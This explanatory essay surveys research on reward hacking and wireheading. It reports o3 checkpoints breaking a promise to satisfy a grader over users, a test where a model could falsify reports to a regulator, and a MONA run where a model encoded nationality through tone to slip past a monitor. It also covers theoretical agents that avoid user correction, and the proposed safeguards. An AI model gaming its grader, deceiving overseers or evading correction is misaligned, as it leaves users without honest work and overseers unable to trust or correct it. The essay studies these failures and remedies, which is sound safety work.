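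To change one of the model's beliefs, the researchers trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One set said that OpenAI's grader preferred a certain style of Python code, and a matching set said that it preferred the opposite style. A model that changed its style to match the grader's preference might seem to be seeking reward.

It might also have inferred that users wanted the same thing. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favoured a certain style. It concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues therefore always gave a second authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, the opposite preference to the grader's. If R is the rate at which the model writes in style f, their measure is

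$$\Delta_f=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: }f,\ \text{other: not }f)-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: not }f,\ \text{other: }f)$$

where logit p is log(p/(1 − p)). A positive number means that the grader's preference outweighs the other authority's.

They first tested the method on three models they had trained to please a known authority. It usually identified the right authority, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. In the o3 checkpoints, the grader's advantage over every other authority, averaged across 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. The balance between users and leadership hardly changed, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to invented documents in general. The trend was weaker and less certain on some evaluations, including a set of realistic programming exercises.

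The most striking results come from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to choose between breaking the promise and leaving the task unfinished. In the invented documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership disagreed about which choice was better. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and gives the gap in logits as well.

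| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise almost as often before it had seen any documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty made the difference. The model became honest when it held this belief, even though it had learned that its developers' leaders preferred a finished task, but honesty of that kind lasts only as long as the belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

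Training that rewards cheating strengthens a model's tendency to favour what its grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues compared two open models with versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

These results are hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Turner's claim. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but data attached to the request revealed a grader that rewarded even ones. The late checkpoint satisfied the grader instead of the user. This fits Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which takes the reward and leaves the task undone. The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, but in tests designed to reveal such behaviour, the early and late checkpoints aimed their final action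 at the grader in 39–42% of cases.

Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represented easily cheated environments differently from others, and that suppressing its representation of the grader lowered its reward in training. The drop suggests that the model earned some of its reward by taking the grader into account, rather than purely through habit. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how they were scored.

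Learning to cheat may affect more than a model's attitude to graders. In late 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process. Once successful cheating passed 2% of attempts, the model's misbehaviour increased on all six of their evaluations. In the comparison run, the same tasks discouraged cheating. Because the documents told the model how to cheat, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover such tricks alone. The wider misbehaviour also differs from pursuing reward, since a model that has learned to cheat could become worse in many ways without caring about its score.

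The evidence therefore supports a limited version of the claim that trained systems plan for reward. Some models work out what a grader is likely to reward and choose actions accordingly, against the wishes of users and developers. Højmark and colleagues can't tell whether such a model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim. They found the behaviour within single tasks, which is far less than the household robot does when it gives up ten days of ratings to copy itself to rented computers. To find out whether a model would make that kind of trade, researchers would have to offer it less reward now in exchange for control over the grader later.

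### Do the newest models still cheat?

The late o3 checkpoint was never released as a product, and released models have changed quickly. In December 2026, the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a public tracker that includes a test of reward hacking. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five attempts at every variant. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

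By contrast, METR found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earlier in the year than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup, according to Højmark and colleagues. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and low rates are not entirely new. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* covered 13 leading models and reported rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Still, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% on a single test suggests that how much a model cheats depends heavily on how developers train it.

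Gray Swan counts several kinds of behaviour as cheating, including tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using. That is a serious fault in an assistant, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent was pursuing a high score.

Byrnes expected this kind of improvement. When a reader asked him in 2025 about o3's lying and cheating, he called it a minor problem that the big companies would soon correct with methods they already had. Such corrections don't reassure him, because he thinks developers will keep training away the visible warning signs, congratulating themselves each time, until they have an agent that can hide them.

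Højmark and colleagues give a more immediate reason for caution. A model that seeks its grader's approval will stop cheating when it expects the grader to punish cheating, and will then score as well as an honest model. Some models also recognise the tests. When a grader's preferences conflicted with a user's, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code the way the user wanted.

A low cheating rate is good for ordinary users, whatever the reason for it. In 1,000 tasks like Gray Swan's, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 628 times. But the reason matters when users give these models work that no one will check. Developers could take a model with a low rate, give it documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means, and then repeat the promise test. If the model still kept its promise, its honesty would not depend on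 what it thought the grader rewarded.

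## Does it help to treat preferences as evidence about the goal?

The late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise only when it believed that its grader rewarded honesty. Building an agent whose goal isn't the reward is a more ambitious remedy than improving the grader. The household robot's goal would be whatever its owner wants, and it would treat her ratings only as evidence of what that is. Entering its own 10 would then be pointless, because the robot would know where the 10 came from and learn nothing from it about what she wants.

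A reward maximiser picks the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that treats ratings as evidence considers every utility function u that its owner might have, meaning every way of assigning values to outcomes. It picks the action a whose outcomes s have the highest expected value, given what it knows so far:

$$\max_a \sum_s P(s\mid a)\sum_u P(u\mid \text{evidence so far})\,u(s)$$

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that its owner wants a clean house and 10% sure that she wants high numbers on the tablet. Cleaning honestly is worth 8 either way. Leaving the house dirty and entering a 10 is worth 0 if she wants a clean house and 10 if she wants high numbers. A reward maximiser compares 10 with 8 and cheats. A robot that treats her ratings as evidence about what she wants compares 0.1 × 10 = 1 with 8 and cleans. It might still clean the house and then change her 8 to a 10, which is worth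 8.2, in case she wants high numbers. Treating ratings as evidence therefore removes most of the incentive to cheat, and how much remains depends on the robot's beliefs about her.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

The simplest design of this kind has a fixed goal. A reinforcement learner predicts what number its reward program will produce and plans to raise it. Dewey proposed *observation-utility agents*, which instead score each future they consider with their current utility function. Rewriting that function does not raise a future's score, because the original version does the scoring.

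Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could change any part of their own code, including their reward functions. They apply it to the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, where the reward function starts with the wrong signs, giving +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The table shows how three plans score on the reward the agent would observe and on its initial reward function.

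| Plan | Reward the agent would observe | Score by the starting function |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and deliver two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user and deliver the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Alter the diamond setting and deliver everything | 3 | 1 |

Tampering is the best plan for a reward maximiser, but an agent that uses its starting function prefers to deliver two rocks. For this agent, visiting the user is the worst plan, because it foresees that the correction would lead it to deliver the diamond, which its starting function scores at −1. It therefore avoids the user and gathers rocks, which prevents the user from correcting its mistaken goal.

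Everitt and colleagues describe another version that ignores such changes when it plans. At every step, it chooses as if it would follow its present function for the rest of the game, so it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. In the gridworld, the agent's shortest route crosses the user's tile, where it receives the corrected function. It then plans with that function and gathers the diamond. If the user had stood in a far corner, the same agent would have gathered rocks.

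Designers have to decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. Some existing algorithms may already favor one of these. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will then take the actions it currently estimates to be best, and Everitt and colleagues suggest that it may naturally ignore future changes to the reward function. SARSA uses the action the agent actually takes next, and some variants may take those changes into account.

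Their proofs also need assumptions that are easy to miss. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, an agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world, not its own settings. For the agent that foresees changes, the settings must carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter them to learn something from the user's reaction.

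An agent can still give an intact reward function false information. In another version of the gridworld, the agent sees only four tiles and can paste pictures of diamonds over its view. If the function counts the diamonds in view, the agent gets the most reward by pasting four pictures and walking to the goal area. Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead. An agent that remembers pasting the pictures doesn't believe it has found four diamonds.

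This requires a reward function that can still interpret the agent's beliefs after further training changes how the agent stores them. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that stores 90% confidence in the first of two possible situations as (0.9, 0.1). If a retrained model stored the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9), the old reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour.

### Why a learner might avoid asking

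People can't write down everything they want, so a useful agent has to learn its goal. Dewey's *value learners* start with many possible utility functions and a rule for how experience changes the probability of each one. They score a possible future by averaging the utility functions' values for it, weighted by the probabilities they would assign after experiencing it.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post, explains why this matters using the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose delivering to the right place is worth 10, delivering to the wrong place is worth nothing, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 1. If the drone scored its plans with its present 50–50 beliefs, going straight to either place would be worth 5, and finding out first would be worth only 4. If it instead scored finding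 out first with the beliefs it will have once it knows where the customer is, that plan would be worth 9.

But an agent that takes its future beliefs into account may also try to influence them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), Armstrong describes an agent that gives a 50% probability to the moral view that baking cakes is good and 50% to the view that causing deaths is good. It can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can ask its programmers first, and it has worked out that they will say "cake".

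If the agent asks, it will learn that cake is good and bake one, for a value of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain undecided and cause three deaths, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. If its options were instead three cakes or one death, it would have a strong incentive to get the answer "cake", and would give up some value to make sure that someone said it. Armstrong lists subtler ways to get a convenient answer, such as leading questions, ambiguous wording and asking people when they are tired.

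The agent's mistake is failing to update its beliefs when it already knows what the answer will be. Armstrong's first remedy is a rule he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. For every action, the probability the agent expects, on average, to assign to a utility function afterwards must equal the probability it assigns now. An agent that expects to hear "cake" must therefore already believe that cake is the right goal. It can still learn from an answer it can't predict, because the possible changes in its beliefs average out to zero.

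This rule is still too weak. Suppose the agent can produce either three of whichever is easier to make, cake or death, or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Without advice, it will produce three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source would tell it that "the moral value is the hard one", it would produce only one, for a value of 1, so it prefers not to hear the advice. The rule allows this because cake and death each remain 50% likely on average. Armstrong's stronger version requires the probabilities to balance given any fact, such as that cake is easy to make. An agent that follows it can't avoid the moral conclusion by refusing to ask.

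Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that pursues one utility function until an approved change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by causing or preventing the change. It would accept new instructions but, like the gridworld agent that ignores corrections, wouldn't look for them. Designers still have to specify which changes count as approved, so that it doesn't accept a new goal from a thief.

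### Comparing two predictions of the reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use a related principle to limit an agent's actions. Their agent learns a utility function from its rewards, but they first show that this alone does not prevent tampering. If the agent takes each reward at face value as evidence, the value it expects from any action equals the reward it expects, so it tampers with its reward whenever an ordinary reward maximiser would.

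Their example is a chess program that can either reach a neutral position or lose. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the correct hypothesis, that losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to the hypothesis that losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both. The program can also alter its sensor so that it always reports 1. If it loses and receives a 1, it will infer that losing is worth 1. It therefore alters the sensor and loses on purpose, because it values that plan at 1 and the neutral position at 0.

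To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter have the program make two predictions for each state s that an action might lead to:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)\quad\text{for every reward } r$$

B is the probability that the sensor will report r. C is the probability that r is the state's true value, according to the program's current beliefs about utility. The program may take an action only if the two agree. If it loses with an altered sensor, a reward of 1 has a probability of 100% under B but only 1/3 under C, so that action is forbidden. Losing with an unaltered sensor is permitted, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the program ranks the neutral position higher.

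The constraint is attractive because nobody has to list the ways of tampering. It rules out any action that is predicted to make the sensor report more reward than the state warrants. It still allows some harmless tampering, such as fixing the sensor at 0 in the neutral position, where the reward would be 0 anyway. In a simulation with 20 states and ten possible utility functions, a reward maximiser always altered its sensor to get the highest reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states where the sensor reported accurately.

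The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that B and C agree whenever nobody has tampered, which is hard to arrange. In the simulation, the researchers arranged this by identifying two states they knew were free of tampering and working out C from the agent's predictions there. Their model also assumes that an untampered reward equals the true value. If an owner sincerely overrates the smell of bleach, that assumption fails, and the agent would learn her mistake along with her wishes.

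### Learning from what people do and say

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their actions instead of their ratings, assuming that they pursue the goal well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) extends this to a game between a person and a robot. Both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows the reward function.

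The robot then has a reason to watch and learn, and the person has a reason to teach. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that the person may accept a worse result to give the robot more information. An owner might cook more slowly than usual so that the robot can see what she checks before serving chicken. But to teach as well as possible, she also has to think about how the robot learns. Exact solutions to the game are also hard to compute.

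In the gridworld, such an agent visits the user first if it knows that the user's correction is trustworthy. Suppose it thinks the user is equally likely to want only diamonds or only rocks. If it guesses, its expected reward is zero, because a delivery that is good if the user wants one is equally bad if the user wants the other. If it visits the user, it will earn 1 per step for the diamond or 2 for the rocks, an average of 1.5. Everitt and colleagues show that, under assumptions like those for the earlier designs, the agent's only reason to influence the user's data is to make the data more informative. The agent therefore has no reason to fake an answer, but it could still have a reason to interrogate the user by force.

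An agent can also get feedback about situations other than the one it is in, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. Suppose the robot knows that at most one of two rooms, the shower and the kitchen, distorts the feedback it receives there. With ordinary rewards, it observes a 0 in the shower and a 1 in the kitchen. Either value could be false, so both rooms might be good, both might be bad, or only the kitchen might be good. If it instead receives feedback about both rooms in each room, and gets "shower 0, kitchen 1" both times, those values must be true, because at least one of the rooms doesn't distort feedback.

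Such feedback can come from the owner's demonstrations, stories about how people behave, or careful human evaluations of a few situations. It works well against faulty sensors, which usually affect the place where the robot is rather than the place the feedback describes, but less well against human mistakes, since an owner who is wrong about bleach will be wrong about it in every room. The earlier impossibility result still applies if every source could be wrong in the same way.

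Another way to protect the evidence is to ask what people would have said if the agent had left them alone. An agent with a *counterfactual reward function* imagines that it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, predicts what reward function the user would then have given it, and optimizes that function in the real world. In the gridworld, the harmless policy is to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would have rewarded diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. The household robot would gain nothing by frightening its real owner, because the owner in the imagined world isn't afraid.

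The agent needs a good causal model of the user, and it may ignore corrections that the user would not have made if it had followed a harmless policy instead. For example, if a robot's harmless policy is to sit in a cupboard, its owner would never have complained about a burnt dinner under that policy, so the robot might disregard her real complaint.

| Agent in the gridworld | What it does | Intended reward per step |
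|---|---|---|
| Maximises the reward it will observe | Alters a setting and gathers everything | −1 |
| Uses its present function and foresees changes | Avoids the user and gathers rocks | −2 |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes | Crosses the user's tile and gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Learns the goal directly | Visits the user first, then gathers the diamond | 1 |
| Uses a counterfactual reward function | Predicts the user's correction and gathers the diamond | 1 |

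The worst result comes from an agent that never tampers, because resistance to tampering is only as good as the goal it protects.

### The hard problem of wireheading

Observation-utility agents solve what Demski calls the *easy problem* of wireheading, which is to stop an agent from rewriting a function it has already been given. The *hard problem* is to make an agent satisfy a person without giving it a reason to make the person easier to satisfy. If the robot's function measures how contented its owner is, leaving the function unaltered doesn't protect her, because it gives its highest score to a future in which the robot has drugged her into permanent contentment.

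*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by asking whether pressing a magic button that could rewrite people's brains would have positive expected value for the agent. Even a program that only labels handwritten 9s can fail if people supply the updates to its utility function and it plans ahead to get updates that make its goal easier to satisfy.

Direct learning should pass the test, because it treats what the owner wants as a fact that the robot can discover but can't change. Pressing the button would only spoil the evidence. But people's wants change, often for good reasons. If the robot counted only the owner's original wishes, it would ignore what she had learned since. If it also counted any new wish, it would have a reason to influence what she wants, so designers would have to specify which influences on her wishes are legitimate.

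They also have to supply the model that connects what she says with what she wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that the robot can't learn this model from data within their framework, because it never observes the true reward. In the vase example, she rates an evening 9 when the robot has hidden the pieces. Perhaps she knows about hidden breakages and doesn't mind them, so the evening is worth 9 to her, or perhaps she can't see the breakage and the evening is worth 2. Under both explanations she would give the same 9 every time. If the robot gives the first a probability of q, hiding the pieces has an expected value of 9q + 2(1 − q), compared with 4 for reporting the accident. It will hide them whenever q is above 2/7, or about 29%.

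A common model assumes people are *Boltzmann rational*, meaning that they choose between options much as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This doesn't describe people who make the same mistake every time, or data that the agent has tampered with. With a wrong model, an agent could also decide that its owner's command to stop is uninformative and carry on. Everitt and colleagues suggest designing the agent to ignore possible changes to its learning process when it plans, so that it wouldn't resist people replacing a faulty process.

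In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) raises two further difficulties. A system trained to make diamonds might learn to look for carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. If it later adopts a model of physics made of protons, neutrons and electrons, it may find nothing there that counts as a carbon atom. A system trained on examples of happy people could also conclude that smiling mechanical dolls are just as valuable, because the examples included no labelled dolls. The system could ask its programmers about unclear cases, but it would need to know which ones matter. Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about hills, and asks whether people need brains only after its programmers have lost interest.

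Goodhart's law applies to the estimate too. When the robot chose the best of 1,000 dinner plans by a noisy rating, the winner scored about 4.6 but was worth only 2.3. A robot that treats the rating as evidence, and knows how noisy it is, will expect the winner to be worth 2.3 but still choose it. However, it will also have a reason to seek better evidence. If it got a second, independent rating of every plan and averaged the two, the winner would be worth about 2.6. A second rating from someone with the same mistaken beliefs wouldn't help.

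### Approving one step at a time

In 2014, Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 experiments on human comparisons, suggested a different approach. An *approval-directed agent* picks the action its overseer would approve of most, and doesn't plan to win more approval later. A robot built this way wouldn't burn dinner to train its owner to give higher ratings later. It would compare only tonight's ratings, 3 for a burnt dinner and 8 for a good one, and cook properly.

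In Demski's terms, this approach tries to turn the hard problem into the easy one by replacing the utility function with a person's judgment. The overseer then has to supply the foresight, and can approve a dull step because it will be useful later. But developers still have to trust the agent's model of what the overseer would approve, and an agent that doesn't plan ahead for itself may lose out to one that does.

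Google DeepMind tested a version of the idea with language models. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a method whose full name is "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^{I}(s,a)+r^{A}(s,a)$$

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The aim is to prevent cheating that takes several steps, even if the overseer would not recognise it. An agent has no reason to prepare a trick that pays off later if the later reward doesn't count towards the preparation.

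In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program, then the program itself. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for a program that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its reward rose while its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better programs.

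In another experiment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio, but warned of an "extremely low margin" for an otherwise identical English applicant. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it did about as well as possible without that information.

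The monitor contributed little to the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still conveyed nationality through tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

The third test was Camera Dropbox, a gridworld in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports DeepMind's published data for neural-network agents. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. MONA produced no cheating and the intended behaviour in 99.9% of cases.

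Those agents received approval calculated from a policy that was already known to behave well, which no developer would have for a new task. Heath therefore replaced that policy with two simple classifiers trained to predict intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that mostly fails has few chances to cheat. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath tried most settings only once.

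The source of the approval affects whether the model cheats. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a frozen copy of the model decided after reading the rewritten application, the model went back to cheating by learning to choose a tone that swayed the copy. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step seems sensible, without waiting to see how well it turns out. Even a prediction market could reintroduce the problem, because traders might notice the coded nationality, expect a high reward and bid up the approval.

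MONA also leaves approval as the reward for each step, so it doesn't prevent flattery or any other cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that looked up the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues find that the agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever approves its current action, and loses only the incentive to prepare for later approvals. They recommend steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

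The drawback of MONA is that the agent won't learn good plans that its overseer can't appreciate. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but was brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. In a household, a baffling plan with a high predicted rating might be brilliant, or it might be another case like the broken vase. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could still mostly detect and correct cheating. They intended it for systems far more capable than people, but the individual steps of those systems will also be the hardest for people to judge.

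## How far can the harm be limited while ratings remain the reward?

Developers still train on people's preferences because they have no better measure of much of what people want. A program can check whether code runs, but nobody has written one that can check whether advice about a quarrel was wise. Wang and colleagues point out that even truthfulness and safety are hard to define in terms simple enough for a program to apply. Ratings can also be useful, as they were in choosing the best of 1,000 dinner plans. The practical problem is to keep most of that benefit while preventing failures like the hidden vase and the self-awarded 10.

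### Staying close to the starting model

The simplest precaution is to stop training early, at the peak of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Maier and colleagues object that nobody can locate the peak in advance. A developer can still look for it during training by having experts check some answers from each saved version of the model, and stop when the answers get worse. This is slow and expensive, because the experts would have to check about 1,500 answers from each version to have a four-in-five chance of noticing a drop in the share of correct answers from 60% to 55%. They could also miss harm that falls on a few people, as it did in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

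The KL penalty limits optimisation without anyone choosing when to stop. Developers hope that a reward model will be accurate for answers like those the starting model gives, so a policy that stays close to the starting model should be safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that staying close is not enough if the reward's error is heavy-tailed.

Suppose the starting model gets a reward above some high threshold t with probability p(t). A new policy does so with probability c/t and otherwise behaves as before. Each of these answers scores more than t, so the change adds roughly c or more to the average reward. Its KL divergence from the starting model is about

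$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{p(t)}$$

If the tail is heavy, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t rises, while the gain in reward stays at c or more. If the tail is light, log(1/p(t)) grows at least in proportion to t, so the divergence doesn't vanish.

The table applies this to the heavy-tailed dinner plans, where V is standard normal and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x². Every policy in the table raises the average rating by about 10. The last column shows the largest change in average true value that any policy with the same divergence could cause.

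| Threshold for the error | Chance of exceeding it at the start | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence | Largest possible change in average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 200 | 0.038 | 0.27 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 200,000 | 0.00007 | 0.01 |

In the last row, the policy behaves as before except in one case in 200,000, where it gets a rating in the millions. The change adds almost nothing to the penalty and does not improve the owner's dinners.

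Such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence will both keep growing, in which case true value could grow too. They also show that when errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening the penalty raises V without limit, provided V has no maximum. A reward function with a maximum also prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but Gans's three answers show that optimising such a reward can still do harm.

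Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which looked mostly light-tailed. A chatbot would almost never write the highest-scoring string their search found. A policy that produced this string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35, the same divergence as choosing the best of 1.7 million ordinary answers. The KL penalty would therefore have worked well against this particular trick. But they warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, and they conclude that the penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

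### Which distance to penalise

The usual penalty compares the choices that two policies make, but similar choices can lead to very different results. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves an evening. Under its starting policy, on one evening in 1,000, its first move is to open the door to its owner's study, and it then stays in the study for the rest of the evening. A new policy always opens the door first and otherwise chooses as before. The policies diverge by log 1,000, or 6.9, at that first move, which averages only 0.007 per move over the evening. Yet the robot now spends nearly all its time in the study instead of 0.1% of it.

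Laidlaw and colleagues therefore propose penalising changes in the *occupancy measure*, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state. According to *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on their research, developers should also replace the KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_s Q(s)\left(\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}-1\right)^2$$

Q(s) is the starting policy's share of time in state s, and P(s) is the new policy's. Squaring the ratio P(s)/Q(s) leads to a very large penalty when the new policy makes a rare state common. For the robot in the study, the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures is about 6.9, and the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000.

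Both changes matter. Kwa and colleagues note that their theorem applies to the KL divergence even when developers compute it on occupancy measures. By contrast, all three policies in the table of heavy-tailed dinner plans have a chi-squared divergence of about 25, so they no longer count as close to the starting policy. Even heavier tails could make this penalty fail too. In basic RLHF, switching to occupancy measures doesn't change the KL penalty, because the policy makes only one choice, the complete answer.

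Laidlaw and colleagues tried their method in five environments, including RLHF, and found that it worked better than the usual penalties. *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes another alternative to the KL penalty. The method steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate, based on a theoretical link between a reward model's accuracy and how flat the reward is around the policy that training settles on.

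### Choosing at random among the better options

A developer can also change how the learner uses its ratings. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantiliser*, which picks at random from the best few per cent of options instead of taking the best one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

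The quantiliser starts from a distribution D of actions that people trust, such as the plans a careful human housekeeper would make. It ranks them by rating, keeps the top fraction q and chooses among those with the same relative odds as before. Since the plans it keeps made up a fraction q of the original probability, the probability of each one rises by a factor of 1/q. No plan's probability rises by more than that. If h(a) is the harm that action a does and the ratings miss, and h is never negative, then

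$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[h]=\sum_a Q_q(a)\,h(a)\;\le\;\sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[h]$$

The developer doesn't have to know which plans are harmful. It is enough to know that the housekeeper's plans do little harm on average.

Suppose one in 1,000 of her plans does hidden damage worth 20 points, so the average harm is 0.02 points per plan. Ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and are accurate except that they miss this damage.

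| Share of plans kept | Average rating above the housekeeper's | Most harm possible on average | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 0.2 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 2.06 | 0.4 | 1.66 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 20 | −16.6 |

Keeping about the top 5% of plans gives the best guarantee. In the last row, the damaging plans may be exactly the ones with the highest ratings, so a robot that chose only from the top thousandth could do damage every evening. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, because taking the best of n answers makes any answer at most n times as likely as in a single sample. When n is 20, the bound on harm is the same as for the top 5%.

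*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows how much the guarantee depends on its assumptions. If the housekeeper's plans also have hidden benefits, which the ratings miss, these benefits can offset serious damage and make her average look harmless. With hidden benefits of up to one point per plan, the guarantee for the top 5% falls by another 19 points. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden harms do, either copying the housekeeper or taking the top-rated plan has a better guarantee than quantilising. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden harms have a limit, only copying has a guarantee.

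Carey also tested quantilisers in three games. In one, the proxy rewarded a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward, when the goal was to keep hopping and cover ground. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored highly on the proxy in all three games but did badly at the real task. The quantilisers did better at the real task in every game, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, when they copied the top 1% of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, even though the theory offered a guarantee for one of them, a pinball game. These quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated ideal quantilisers.

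Randomness can also protect against rewards that are simply false. Everitt and colleagues analysed a quantiliser that visits every state, then settles in a random one whose observed reward is above a threshold. Let ρ be the share of corrupt states, and set the threshold at 1 − √ρ. If high rewards are common enough for at least a share √ρ of all states to reach it, at most √ρ of the states it chooses from are corrupt. The others are worth at least 1 − √ρ, so the expected true reward per step is at least

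$$(1-\sqrt{\rho})^2$$

When 0.1% of states are corrupt, a quantiliser's regret is at most about 0.06 per step. In the earlier example of 100 rooms, the cautious learner had a regret of 0.99. A quantiliser would choose among the 15 rooms that showed a reward of 0.86 or more, and its average regret would be about 0.14.

In a small gridworld with one false tile and four good ones, an ordinary learner averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while the best quantiliser averaged 0.77. Results varied widely between runs because a quantiliser that happens to pick the false tile stays there. With only one good tile, the best quantiliser averaged 0.38.

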